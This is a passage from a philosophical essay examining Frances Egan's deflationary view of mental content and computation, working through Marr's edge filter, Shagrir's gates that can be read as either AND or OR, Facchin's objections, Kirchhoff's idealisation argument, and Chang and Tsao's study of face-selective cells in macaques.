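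The same arithmetic shows how the blur removes noise. If the raw readings along an evenly lit wall alternated between 10 and 12, their second differences would alternate between 4 and −4, and each change of sign would falsely indicate an edge. Smoothing turns the readings into a steady 11, which removes these false edges.

### The same numbers in the ear

The same numbers illustrate Egan's point that the filter could serve hearing as well as sight. Imagine eight auditory cells that respond to eight neighbouring pitches, from low to high. A sound is faint at the four lower pitches and loud at the four higher ones, so the cells give the readings 10, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50. From these readings, the same filter again produces 0, 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0, 0. The change of sign now marks a jump in loudness between the fourth and fifth pitches, even if there is no edge nearby.

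Egan concludes that what a mechanism computes does not depend on what its states are about. The filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or in a brain in a vat. She thinks it plausible that each sense has such a mechanism, since smoothing has many uses.

Her other main example comes from a theory of reaching by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. On this theory, the brain works out where the hand is from the angles of the joints and signals from the muscles. It then subtracts the hand's position from the target's position to find the movement it needs, and converts the result into changes in the joint angles. If the target is 30 cm to the right of some reference point and 40 cm ahead of it, and the hand is 10 cm to the right and 15 cm ahead, the subtraction is

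(30, 40) − (10, 15) = (20, 25).

The hand must move 20 cm to the right and 25 cm forward. Egan points out that a sailor could use the same calculation to find buried treasure. If the treasure is 30 miles east and 40 miles north of the home port, and the ship is 10 miles east and 15 miles north of the port, the ship must travel 20 miles east and 25 miles north.

These examples show the difference between mathematical and cognitive content:

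| Mechanism | Mathematical content | Cognitive content |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in the visual system | The numbers that go into the filter and those that come out | Light intensities and edges |
| The same filter in the auditory system | The same numbers | Loudness at each pitch and jumps in loudness |
| Subtraction in reaching | Two vectors and their difference | Where the target and hand are, and the movement between them |

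Describing a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes lets scientists apply mathematics they already understand. It also gives Egan a reason to claim that cognitive content is not essential, because the filter computes the same function when its cognitive content changes.

That reason depends on sorting mechanisms by the functions they compute. Orlandi doubts that the states of the visual filter and an auditory one would be of the same kind, and notes that one type of barometer can serve as either an altimeter or a tyre gauge. A repairer might sort such instruments by how they work, while a pilot would sort them by what they measure. The row of numbers shows that the first way of sorting is possible, but not that cognitive science has to use it.

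### What belongs to the theory

A computational theory includes more than a function. Egan divides what she calls the "theory proper" into five parts:

1. the mathematical function that the mechanism computes
2. the algorithm, or step-by-step method, by which it does so
3. the structures that the algorithm works on
4. the processes that operate on these structures
5. general facts about the organism's normal environment

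The light readings illustrate the difference between the function and the algorithm. One algorithm smooths the row and then takes second differences. Another works in one step, adding a quarter of the reading two places to the left to a quarter of the reading two places to the right, then subtracting half the reading at the point itself. At position 4 this gives 2.5 + 12.5 − 5 = 10, as before. The two algorithms agree at every position, so they compute the same function, but a brain would need different connections for each. A complete theory would also describe how neurons realise the structures and processes.

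The first four parts describe the mechanism without mentioning its surroundings. A scientist could use them to predict its output anywhere, even where that output was useless. But they do not explain why the mechanism helps an animal to see, because a change of sign in a series of numbers is of no use by itself.

The fifth part, the ecological component, fills this gap. In our world, a sharp change in light that remains at the same place under both narrow and wide blurs usually has a physical cause, such as a change in the depth or angle of the surface, an increase in how much light the surface reflects, or the end of a shadow. Marr's theory relies on other facts of this kind, for instance that objects usually keep their shape as they move, and none of these facts is about representation.

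Suppose a dog lifts its paw to step onto a kerb. Light from the kerb produces a row of readings, the filter's output changes sign, and later processes use this change to guide the leg. Since such changes usually occur at physical boundaries, the movement usually suits the ground. On another day the dog comes to the edge of a dark shadow on a flat road. The filter computes the same function, but now the shadow causes the change of sign, so the dog lifts its paw needlessly. Egan would say that this explains both the success and the failure without using the notion of content.

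### What the gloss is for

If the theory proper is enough, scientists need some other reason to say that cells represent edges. Egan thinks that glosses are common in science. Niels Bohr described the atom as a planetary system, and James Clerk Maxwell described lines of force as fluid moving through tubes. In both cases, a familiar picture made the theory easier to grasp. The comparison is imperfect because atoms contain no planets, whereas the edges that vision scientists mention do exist and affect the cells.

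The gloss serves mainly to link the theory to the capacity that scientists set out to explain. They begin with an everyday description, such as "the animal sees what is where", which already implies that the animal gets something right. The theory proper describes derivatives, firing rates and regularities in the environment. Someone could understand all this and still wonder what it had to do with seeing. Saying that the output represents edges provides what Egan calls the "connective tissue" between the two descriptions.

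This is the basis of Egan's disagreement with Noam Chomsky, who also distinguishes the theory of vision from its informal presentation. Chomsky thinks that notions such as "solving a problem" and "making a mistake" reflect our own parochial interests and have no place in science. Egan agrees that they do not belong in the theory proper, but she thinks that scientists still have to show how the theory bears on them, because our interest in such things is why we wanted a theory of vision.

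The gloss also helps people keep track of causes. The chain of events between an object and an animal's movement has too many links to follow at once, and naming a content draws attention to the ones that matter. Marr labelled one of the structures in his theory EDGE. As Egan remarks, "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17" would have identified it just as well, but readers would have had to remember what the structure did. When too many different things in the world can cause an output, theorists sometimes find it clearer to assign it a nearer content, such as a sudden change in the image.

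Ascriptions of content have a third use early in research, before there is much of a theory to explain. Scientists may suspect that something in V1 represents edges without knowing which cells are involved or what they compute. The ascription is then a placeholder that guides their search, and they may revise it once they have found the structures and measured what these respond to. In the slides for a 2018 talk, Egan allows that fictionalism is the right attitude to representational talk at this stage.

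Finally, the gloss determines which runs of a process count as accurate and which count as mistakes. If we say that the dog's filter detects edges, its response to the kerb is accurate and its response to the shadow is a mistake. But Marr's theory lists changes in illumination among the causes of the structure EDGE, so if we take "edge" to cover all the causes on the list, the response to the shadow is accurate too. The theory proper gives the same account of the filter on either reading of "edge".

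Egan distinguishes mistakes of this kind from miscalculation. An adder that overheats and gives 6 for 2 and 3 has failed to compute its usual function. The filter that responds to a shadow has computed its usual function correctly, but in circumstances where this does not help the dog.

### A textbook for two planets

Egan uses a thought experiment to show how much the choice of gloss can depend on its audience. A visual mechanism called Visua computes the depth of nearby surfaces by comparing the images in the two eyes. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects, and the textbook says it represents edges. A physical duplicate, Twin Visua, exists on a planet where light behaves differently. The same states vary with shadows there, and tracking shadows helps the creatures see what is around them. The two mechanisms compute the same functions with the same algorithms and neural hardware.

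A publisher then asks for a single edition to sell on both planets. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" would be right in both places, so the author invents the word "edgedow" to cover both and writes that the mechanism represents edgedows. The new edition sells badly on Earth because readers there want to know how they see edges and now need an appendix to find out. Egan concludes that textbook writers ascribe content to answer local readers' questions, and that a cognitive science for every possible planet would probably not ascribe ordinary contents at all.

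The story supports the claim that content is not essential to a computational state, since the mechanism stays the same while the best description of its content changes. It gives weaker support to the claim that nothing natural fixes content. Many realists expect duplicates with different histories or surroundings to represent different things, so they can say that Visua represents edges while its twin represents shadows. Orlandi points out about similar cases that a state can mean something in one system even if it could have meant something else in another.

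The word "edgedow" is harder for the realist to deal with. On Earth, a shadow in poor light can set off Visua's response to edges, which is a mistake if Visua represents edges but not if it represents edgedows. A realist therefore has to explain why the content on Earth is "edge", and can't do so by pointing out that readers understand the word easily. Theories that appeal to function might explain it by which of the two contents helped Visua's owners in the past. Egan doubts that such theories ever narrow the choice to a single content, so the Visua example ultimately relies on the same argument from indeterminacy as the frog example.

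### How mathematical content lost its standing

Egan has consistently treated cognitive content as part of the gloss, but her account of mathematical content has changed. In *How to think about mental content* (online 2013, print 2014), she argues against Chomsky that the structures in a computational theory do represent something, namely mathematical objects. She holds that they have this content essentially, since a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different mechanism. On this account, mathematical content belongs to the theory proper. Egan doubts that any natural relation connects a brain state with a number, but she thinks computational theories can succeed without such a relation.

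The same paper also contains the beginnings of a weaker view. Egan writes that describing a mechanism as computing a function just is treating its inputs and outputs as representing the function's arguments and values. She adds that even this content has a pragmatic rationale, because it lets theorists choose from a toolbox of functions they already understand.

Her statements were most realist in 2018. In a chapter that year for a handbook on the computational mind, she repeated that mathematical content is essential and admitted that nobody had reduced it to anything else. She went further in the slides from the same year, writing that the states of a computing system literally represent the arguments and values of the function, and that "we should be straightforwardly realist about them".

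If a brain state literally represents the number 5, we can ask what makes it do so, just as we can ask what makes R represent flies. Facchin argues that mathematical content, if it is really in the brain, should be as natural and determinate as any other content a realist believes in, and that Egan cannot avoid this requirement by moving the content into the gloss.

Egan's 2025 book replies to Facchin and also compares computation to measurement. As Orlandi describes the comparison, when we say an object has a mass of seven grams, we use a number to pick out a physical property. The object has no further relation to the number 7 that might need explaining. We could equally say its mass is 0.007 kilograms. The numbers are useful because relations between them match relations between masses, so that two seven-gram weights balance a fourteen-gram one. In the same way, the number 5 helps us pick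 out a state by its place in the causal organisation of an adder.

Egan now also describes mathematical content more modestly. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argued in a 2025 book that mathematical content is literally true only of the computational model, not the brain. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, answers that the representational description is "a trivial consequence" of saying that the system computes a certain function. In her précis of January 2026, she adds that there is little point in asking whether the structures involved in reaching really represent specific vectors. The computational description is justified if it captures the causal organisation that makes reaching possible.

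Egan still holds that the brain really computes and that its function identifies the mechanism, but she now thinks this implies less about representation. In 2018 she held that a state of the adder literally represents 5. By 2026 she held instead that the state has a certain causal role, which we describe using the number 5. The later position fits her three claims better, since essential mathematical content would be an exception to the rule that content is never essential. It also gives her an answer to Facchin, because on this view nothing connects a state to a number, so she has no connection to explain.

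But Orlandi asks whether mathematical content, understood in this way, deserves to be called content at all. If it does not, the theory proper contains no representations of anything, which is close to what Egan once criticised in Chomsky. Egan can still say, against Chomsky, that the gloss serves a legitimate purpose, but after this change she can no longer say as forcefully that the theory itself is about structures that represent something.

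### Between the realist and the fictionalist

Egan, in *Deflating Mental Representation*, presents deflationism as a third way between realism about content and the view that mental representations are at best useful fictions. She accepts much of what realists say about V1, including that the cells exist, that edges make them fire, that the animal relies on their firing, and that all of this would be true even if there were no scientists. Unlike realists, she doesn't think these facts also give the firing a definite accuracy condition. If a wild cat's filter responds to something other than its usual cause, Egan thinks the response is a mistake only relative to a gloss.

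Egan's disagreement with fictionalists starts with computation. She argues that the brain computes in the same sense as a hand calculator, and that if computation were only a metaphor, as some people think, it would not explain how anybody sees or reaches. The description is idealised, but she takes it to be approximately true. She also rejects interpretivism, the view associated with Daniel Dennett, because the structures play their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them, and only their contents depend on interpretation.

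A fictionalist could accept all this and treat only the content as fiction. The two views would then differ over the sentence "these cells represent edges". The fictionalist considers it literally untrue, while Egan calls it shorthand for ecological facts, such as the fact that the cells normally fire when there is an edge, so on her view it is not false. But the sentence also implies that the cells are in error when they fire without an edge, and the ecological facts include only that such firing is unusual. On this point Egan has to say that the sentence is correct relative to the gloss, which is much closer to what a fictionalist would say.

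### What the deflationist takes on

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of the position "uneasy bedfellows". To hold them together, Egan has to accept at least the following:

1. Brains literally compute, and a computational description can be approximately true of them. Kirchhoff, in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, agrees about approximate truth but thinks that the idealisation rules out realism about vehicles.
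2. Causal facts, without any help from cognitive content, settle which function a system computes. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, doubts this because of an electronic component that one can describe as computing either of two logical functions. In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the facts about how the component responds to different voltages are causal, and that they are enough.
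3. Content is not part of what makes something a vehicle, even if scientists found the vehicle by first guessing what it represented.
4. The theory proper can explain a capacity completely. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) disputes this, arguing that in some neuroscientific studies content meets the standards that Egan herself sets for belonging to the theory.
5. The account describes what scientists actually do. If a neuroscientist claims to have discovered what a cell represents, Egan must be able to say that the real discovery was what the cell responds to and how it affects behaviour.
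6. Accuracy and error exist only relative to a gloss, and so relative to somebody's purposes. Egan has in mind mainly the shared aims of scientific communities.
7. There are people who can supply a gloss. They have aims, they use a public language whose words already mean something, and they describe the capacities they study in terms of knowing and seeing. The deflationist therefore needs an account of their beliefs and words that does not depend on yet another person to gloss them.

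## Whether a computation can be identified without meaning

If brains really compute, something must determine which function each part of a brain computes. Egan cannot say that cognitive content determines this, because what a brain computes would then depend partly on theorists' purposes. She needs the causal facts alone to determine it.

### One gate, two functions

Engineers build digital circuits from logic gates, small components that take voltages as inputs and produce a voltage as output. An OR gate's output counts as true when at least one input does, and an AND gate's output counts as true only when both inputs do. Shagrir argues that the same physical gate can fit both descriptions. The gate, S, distinguishes high voltages (5 to 10 volts) from low ones (under 5 volts), and its output is high when at least one input is high:

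| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high counts as true | If low counts as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| High | Low | High | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| Low | High | High | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| Low | Low | Low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

Gate S outputs a high voltage unless both of its inputs are low. It is an OR gate if high counts as true and an AND gate if low counts as true, though nothing in the gate itself changes. Both descriptions fit the same voltages because saying that at least one input is high is logically equivalent to denying that both are low.

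Shagrir then connects S to a robot arm in two ways that seem to require different labels. The arm has a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. In scenario 1, a pressed sensor sends S a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. In scenario 2, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm.

| Sensors pressed | Scenario 1: voltages | Scenario 1: arm | Scenario 2: voltages | Scenario 2: arm |
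|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | high, high → high | Moves | low, low → low | Moves |
| Left only | high, low → high | Moves | low, high → high | Stays still |
| Right only | low, high → high | Moves | high, low → high | Stays still |
| Neither | low, low → low | Stays still | high, high → high | Stays still |

Shagrir thinks we would explain the arm's behaviour by the OR function in scenario 1, where pressing either sensor is enough, and by the AND function in scenario 2, where both must be pressed. S is the same gate in both scenarios, so something outside it must determine which function explains the behaviour. Shagrir thinks this is content, since high voltages represent pressure in scenario 1 and low voltages represent it in scenario 2. This is an instance of the semantic view of computation, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent.

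Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts determine which computation S performs. How S reacts to given voltages is a fact about S, and the relevant facts outside S are which voltages reach it and what effect they have. These facts may justify a gloss on which the voltages represent pressure, but the gloss does not explain why the arm moves. She says that once we specify how S behaves under each input, its computational description is fully determinate.

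This seems right as an account of the arm. The wiring explains every row of the table, and adding that the voltages represent pressure would not help us predict anything more. But Egan also says that S can be interpreted as an OR gate under certain input voltages and as an AND gate under others, which does not quite fit the example. All four combinations of voltages occur in both scenarios, and each combination produces the same response from S in both. The scenarios differ only in what the sensors send and which output moves the arm.

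The wiring also probably doesn't determine which of the two functions the system computes. In scenario 1, the arm moves when at least one sensor is pressed. This is OR if pressing and moving count as true, but AND if "not pressed" and "still" count as true, because the arm stays still only when both sensors are unpressed. Shagrir mentions that the indeterminacy can extend to an entire system. A full causal description would include the sensors, the gate and the arm, but no rule that pressing counts as true.

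Egan could accept this and treat "OR" and "AND" as conventional labels, much like grams and kilograms, since anything we say about S with one label can be translated into the other by swapping "true" and "false". That would fit her comparison between computation and measurement. But Shagrir points out that if computational theories do not distinguish the OR explanation from the AND explanation, mathematical content is just another gloss and not part of the theory proper.

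Egan could keep the function in the theory proper by saying that the theory specifies only the pattern in the voltage table, which the two labels have in common. This is less than saying that S computes OR, but it is a fact about S that does not depend on content.

### A gate with three voltages

Swapping labels does not deal with a harder case from Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. A gate called P distinguishes low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6 volts) and high (7 to 10 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe P with only the digits 0 and 1, we have to group medium with either low or high. (The order of the inputs makes no difference.)

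| Inputs | Output | Medium grouped with low | Medium grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The first grouping makes P an AND gate and the second makes it an OR gate. Both groupings count the higher voltages as 1, so the difference doesn't come from swapping true and false. We also cannot translate one description into the other. Under the first grouping, inputs of 0 and 0 with an output of 0 could be any of three rows of the table, and the second grouping describes each of those rows differently. The two descriptions differ in Egan's realization function, which determines which physical states count as the same vehicle.

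Larger devices can have the same ambiguity. Shagrir combines P with another three-voltage gate to make a device that adds two binary digits under one grouping, so 1 and 1 give 10 (binary for 2). Under the other grouping, the same device is a pair of OR gates and does not add.

Shagrir uses such cases to argue for the semantic view:

1. A physical system can implement several abstract computing structures at once.
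2. When we classify what it computes, we may count one structure in one context and another structure in a different context.
3. So something must determine which structure counts.
4. That something is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

This argument does not depend on exactly what the states represent. Suppose P's outputs distinguish apples from oranges. If low and medium outputs both represent apples, we should group them and call P an AND gate. If medium and high outputs both represent oranges, we should call it an OR gate. Replacing the two fruits with two colours would not change which function P computes, so Shagrir can agree with Egan that the same filter could be used in the eye and the ear. But if the medium output came to represent the other fruit, P would compute a different function.

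A deflationist can give a similar answer without content, by saying that medium and high outputs both normally occur when there is an orange in front of the device, rather than that both represent oranges. Egan already includes correlations of this kind in the ecological component of the theory. These correlations are a reason to group medium with high if we want to explain how the device sorts fruit.

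Content also helps less with the choice than it seems to. The semantic solution, which Shagrir calls simple and elegant, is simple only if we already know whether the medium output has the same content as the high one. A realist who accepts the naturalistic constraint would have to settle this by appealing to causes, functions or structure, and the frog example shows how hard it is to derive a single content from such facts. If these facts do settle it, we could use them directly to choose the grouping, and if they don't, the function remains as indeterminate as the content. Shagrir allows that content may reduce to natural facts and would still count this as a victory for the semantic view, since content would be involved in identifying the computation. But Egan could cite the same facts without calling them content.

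### Mechanisms without meanings

Philosophers who defend a mechanistic account of computation also try to define it without appealing to content. In Gualtiero Piccinini's version, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between the vehicles, not on what they are made of, so silicon chips and neurons could both follow it.

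Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside a gate may determine which function it computes. He thinks the function depends on the gate's role in a larger mechanism, such as how it interacts with sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Suppose P controls an arm that moves only when the output is high. Medium and low outputs then have the same effect, so we should group them together and call P an AND gate.

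Shagrir replies that a medium output might turn out to move the arm a little. We would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as movement, and each answer supports a different function. Facts about the wider environment may not help, since perhaps only large movements reach most apples, but medium movements may reach small ones. Shagrir claims only that nobody has shown how such facts would settle the matter, not that they never could.

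Shagrir also imagines a case where the two kinds of evidence conflict. Medium and high outputs both represent oranges, but only high outputs move the arm. We would describe P as an OR gate to explain how it sorts fruit, and as an AND gate to explain how it controls the arm. Shagrir gives priority to the OR description because computational scientists often want to explain tasks such as detecting edges, which they describe in terms of content. Egan denies that explaining such a task requires content, and this case doesn't undermine her view, since the outputs' correlation with oranges would support the OR description as well as their content would.

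Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoid the choice. For Dewhurst, P's computational identity consists in the mechanism itself, with its three voltage ranges and its responses to them, so P is computationally neither an AND gate nor an OR gate. But no two machines are physically identical, so it might follow that no two ever compute the same thing. Dewhurst admits that this is a serious problem and suggests leaving it to experts to say which physical properties are relevant.

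Coelho Mollo replaces the voltages with letters. If A, B and C stand for high, medium and low, P's table includes entries such as "A, B → B", and a device made of different materials could have the same table. But on this view, a device with two stable states cannot be computationally equivalent to one with three. Coelho Mollo accepts this because the device with three states is more versatile. Shagrir objects that two fruit sorters that both use AND should count as computing the same thing, even if one has a third state that makes no difference to the sorting. When scientists explain edge detection by Marr's filter, they do not first check whether the cells have finer structure.

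Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, holds that the formal procedure alone determines the computation. A machine built to compute OR by manipulating the symbols 0 and 1 carries out the same steps even if we decide that 0 means true and 1 means false. This account can identify the computation in S, whose two voltage ranges are its symbols, but not by itself the one in P, because we have to know which voltages are instances of the same symbol before we can say what the procedure is.

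Egan could combine these proposals. Coelho Mollo's table would give the most detailed description of P. The AND and OR descriptions both follow from it once we group the letters, so both are true. A theorist can use whichever helps to explain a given capacity. In a comment on her précis, Egan concedes that "explanatory relevance is, in part, a pragmatic notion". On this view, a theorist's purposes affect which true description the theory uses, but not whether that description is true.

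Egan has a reason not to say the same about content, which would mean allowing that a frog's R truly means both "fly" and "small dark moving thing". A BB that triggers R has fooled the frog if R means "fly" but not if it means "small dark moving thing", whereas the descriptions of P all imply the same behavior for a working gate.

However, whether a broken device has miscalculated can depend on which grouping we use. Suppose P overheats and gives a low output for two medium inputs. Under the first grouping, the inputs are 0 and 0 and the output is 0, which is correct for an AND gate. Under the second, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the output is 0, which is a mistake for an OR gate. Egan wants miscalculation to be independent of any gloss, so she would have to appeal to the detailed table and say that P has departed from its usual pattern.

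### Adding presidents

Even the most detailed table contains only letters, so it leaves out the numbers in Egan's theories. Facchin requires mathematical content to be natural and determinate, and argues that no natural fact determines which number each state represents.

On Facchin's reading, Egan's papers suggest that a state represents a number because we can interpret it that way. But too many interpretations fit the system's causes and effects. Suppose a device adds numbers from 1 to 9, and so gives answers from 2 to 18. We could instead map its states onto American presidents in order of office. Under that mapping, when the device computes 7 + 9 = 16, it goes from Jackson (the seventh president) and Harrison (the ninth) to Lincoln (the sixteenth). The vehicles and their causes are the same under both mappings, so nothing in the device makes its states stand for numbers rather than presidents.

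We can sometimes tell which function a device computes without knowing what each of its symbols stands for. Suppose a device with one input turns @ into # and # into @. If the symbols stand for truth values, it computes negation, whichever symbol stands for "true". (If @ stood for 2 and # for ½, it would compute 1/x.) Adding more machinery doesn't settle which symbol stands for "true", because we can still swap the truth values throughout the circuit. For example, if we add such a device to the output of gate S, the result computes "neither" when high counts as true and "not both" when low does.

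Facchin also finds a circle in Egan's account. If a system computes a function because its states represent the function's arguments and values, representation comes first. But if its states represent those values because they fit an interpretation of what the system computes, computation comes first. Facchin thinks that the second order is more promising, but that no existing account of physical computation makes it work:

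- Semantic accounts already assume that computing systems represent something. If this is cognitive content, deflationism is false, and if it is mathematical content, the account assumes what it was supposed to explain.
- Mapping accounts require only that physical changes keep step with the steps of a computation, so they make computation too common.
- Mechanistic accounts exclude most ordinary objects but cannot decide between AND and OR.

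Someone might instead treat mathematical content as a basic fact that needs no explanation. Facchin replies that this would violate the naturalistic constraint and explain nothing. Even if it were a basic fact that a gate computes AND, an engineer could still use it as an OR gate.

Shagrir reports that Egan, in her 2025 book, dismisses deviant mappings because they do not explain anything. On her view, mathematical content serves to characterise the causal organisation that gives the system its cognitive capacity. But the mapping onto presidents also characterises that organisation, though indirectly. To predict the device's output for Jackson and Harrison, we have to count presidents, so we end up doing addition anyway. That makes numbers more convenient to use, but it does not show that the device represents them.

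The reply therefore suits Egan's recent position better than her 2018 claim that such states literally represent numbers. She can now concede Facchin's point about the presidents, because both mappings reveal the same causal pattern and only that pattern needs to be in the device. She can also avoid the circularity by saying that computation comes first and that mathematical content follows trivially from the computational description.

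Orlandi notes that realists will ask why the mathematical description predicts what a system does. They answer that the system computes with vehicles that really have content. This seems unnecessary, at least for the adder. The description succeeds because the device's causes and effects have the same structure as addition, and they would still have it if the device's states represented presidents or nothing at all.

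### The worry that everything computes

Egan's reliance on mappings makes it harder for her to say which physical systems do not compute. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued, roughly, that almost every physical system implements every computation. Suppose a stone has three different temperatures at 9, 10 and 11 o'clock. We could label them 2, 3 and 5 and say that the stone has added 2 and 3.

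Egan can reject this example. In an exchange below *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, she says that an adder's causal organisation must map onto addition over a sufficient range of inputs. Our labels cover only one morning, so we can't use them to work out what the stone would have done with 1 and 4. Shagrir likewise points out that requirements on causes and on how we group physical states can block such arbitrary constructions. These objections don't apply to the gate P, because both groupings use definite voltage ranges and describe how P responds to every combination of inputs.

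Facchin gives a more modest example that is harder to exclude. We can map every state of a stone onto a single symbol, x. Whatever the stone does, it goes from x to x, so it computes the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If things represent whatever they compute with, the stone represents x. That view of representation therefore seems to violate Ramsey's condition that a theory should not count too many things as representations.

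Egan could reply that "representing x" means very little here, since the stone doesn't represent the number 7 just because it has a mass of seven grams. On her view, a representation is a structure to which theorists have good reason to assign cognitive content, and nobody has a reason to do this for the stone. But then mathematical content does not help distinguish representations from other things. Piccinini could exclude the stone more directly, since it doesn't have the function of computing anything.

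### Kirchhoff: no brain matches the mathematics

Michael Kirchhoff's objection would apply even if we agreed on which function V1 is supposed to compute. Marr's formula treats the light reaching the eye as smooth and noise-free, blurs it with a bell curve that extends infinitely far, and then takes derivatives with unlimited precision. Kirchhoff points out in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that neurons cannot do this. He concludes that the formula is true only of the model and that Egan "confuses the map with the territory".

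Egan replies that all theorising leaves things out, and that the natural conclusion is that computational models are approximately true. She thinks the argument from idealisation proves too much. Laptops are noisy physical systems too, so if idealisation meant that brains do not literally compute, laptops would not either, and there would be no physical computers.

Maley, in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, worries that the argument would apply even more widely. When components are wired in parallel, the total current is the sum of the currents through them. This is an elementary fact about circuits, but summing is also a mathematical operation on idealised quantities. Similarly, a standard model of the neuron treats its voltage as changing continuously, although the voltage depends on discrete charged particles. But researchers who measure 45 millivolts across a neuron's membrane do not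 conclude that the voltage exists only in the model.

Kirchhoff accepts that some things compute. In *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley*, he says that a physical computer cannot compute Marr's formula exactly but can approximate it to any precision we choose. But he sees no evidence that nervous systems compute at all. He compares the formula to the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas molecules do not attract or repel one another. We use the law to predict how real gases behave without believing that assumption, and he thinks we can likewise use Marr's formula without believing that neurons compute it.

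The comparison does not clearly favour Kirchhoff. We don't believe all of the gas law's assumptions, but we do believe that the pressure in a sealed container rises with temperature roughly as the law predicts. Egan can treat Marr's formula the same way. She only needs to find cells in V1 whose outputs change roughly as the formula describes, not an infinite bell curve. The simplified edge detector needed no infinite sums, and noisy cells could plausibly approximate what it did.

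Kirchhoff also needs a reason to treat the laptop differently from a brain once he allows that it computes by approximating. Precision does not seem to be that reason, because a pocket calculator that shows only eight digits still adds. A better reason is that we know more about laptops. Maley notes that engineers decide which physical states correspond to which steps of a computation and build the machine to match, whereas neuroscientists have to discover any such correspondence. Egan accepts that we can have better evidence about computers, but denies that this makes computing something different in a brain.

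In the comments, Kirchhoff raises a more serious difficulty, which is that a system might be interpretable as computing a function without actually computing it. Egan asks what else computing could be, besides having a causal organisation that we can interpret this way. She writes that "we can't somehow force the mathematics into the world" and suggests that her opponent is looking for a "magical" extra ingredient.

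But an ordinary gas seems to meet Egan's condition. If we double the absolute temperature of a gas in a sealed container, its pressure roughly doubles. If we map temperatures and pressures onto numbers, the gas multiplies by a constant over a wide range of temperatures, yet few people would call it a computer. Egan's condition therefore does not capture a difference that Maley observes between astrophysics and neuroscience. Astrophysicists use computers to model galaxies and black holes without saying that galaxies or black holes compute anything, whereas neuroscientists say that brains both compute and can be modelled on computers.

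### How much computational realism survives

Shagrir can say that the gas does not compute because it does not represent anything, and Piccinini can say that it does not compute because it does not have the function of computing. Egan rejects Shagrir's answer. To use Piccinini's, she would have to find the function of a neural mechanism in nature, though she could fairly argue that it is easier to establish that a mechanism has the function of computing than that it has the function of detecting flies.

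Her simplest option is to admit that the gas computes in the same thin sense as a brain. Brains are interesting because their computations help to explain how animals see and reach, and this depends on how the rest of the animal uses the results. On this option, we would learn very little by discovering that the brain computes, and the important discoveries would be which computations it carries out and what the animal gains from them.

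This would still be a form of realism, because facts about a brain could show that a computational theory is false. If no blur followed by second derivatives could even roughly reproduce how the cells in V1 respond to patterns of light, Marr would be wrong about those cells, whatever anyone wanted to explain. None of the objections from Shagrir, Facchin or Kirchhoff makes that sort of mistake depend on a theorist's purposes.

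However, Egan cannot infer from this that each neural mechanism computes exactly one function. If some cells' firing rates fall into three bands, as P's voltages do, researchers studying different capacities may group the bands differently. They would then describe the same cells as computing different functions, and both descriptions could be true. The function in the theory proper would still describe something real in the brain, but the choice of function would depend partly on the researchers' interests.

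## Whether content does any explaining

Suppose that brains really compute and that causal facts settle well enough what they compute. A realist could accept this and add that cognitive content explains something the computations leave out. Egan thinks the theory proper leaves nothing for cognitive content to explain.

### Egan's two conditions

The philosopher Johan Heemskerk reconstructs her argument in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*. In outline, it runs:

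1. Content helps to explain a capacity only if it belongs to the theory proper.
2. Content belongs to the theory proper only if scientists use it to individuate brain states (to decide which states are of the same kind) and a natural relation between state and world fixes it.
3. Scientists individuate brain states by the mathematical functions they compute, not by content.
4. Theorists' interests help to fix content, so no natural relation fixes it alone.
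5. So content does not help to explain the capacity.

Egan supports premise 3 with the filter that could serve either the eye or the ear, and premise 4 with cases like the frog.

Requiring content to individuate states looks too strict, even by Egan's own standards. Her theory proper includes the fact that sharp changes in light usually occur at physical boundaries, although this fact does not individuate Marr's filter. So a fact can help explain a capacity without being essential to the mechanism. To show that content explains nothing, Egan also needs her claim that the theory proper is complete without content.

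Heemskerk defends realism in a harder way, by accepting both of Egan's conditions and arguing that some contents meet them. Heemskerk's example comes from research on how monkeys recognise faces.

### A code for faces

Some areas of a macaque's visual cortex contain many cells that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) tried to work out which features of a face make such a cell fire.

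Chang and Tsao started with 200 photographs and marked 58 points on each face by hand to record its shape. They then morphed every photograph so that its points moved to the average positions, which left a picture of the face's appearance (its colouring and texture, for instance) without its individual shape. They used a statistical method called principal components analysis to find the combinations of features that varied most from face to face. They kept 25 of these dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance, so a list of 50 numbers describes each face. A single dimension can change several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

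They generated 2,000 artificial faces in this way, showed them to two monkeys and recorded from 205 cells, 106 in the middle face areas and 99 in an area further forward. On average, a cell's firing depended on about six of the 50 dimensions. Most cells in the middle areas were more sensitive to shape, and most of those further forward were more sensitive to appearance.

A simple formula roughly predicts how fast a cell fires:

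r = s · f + c

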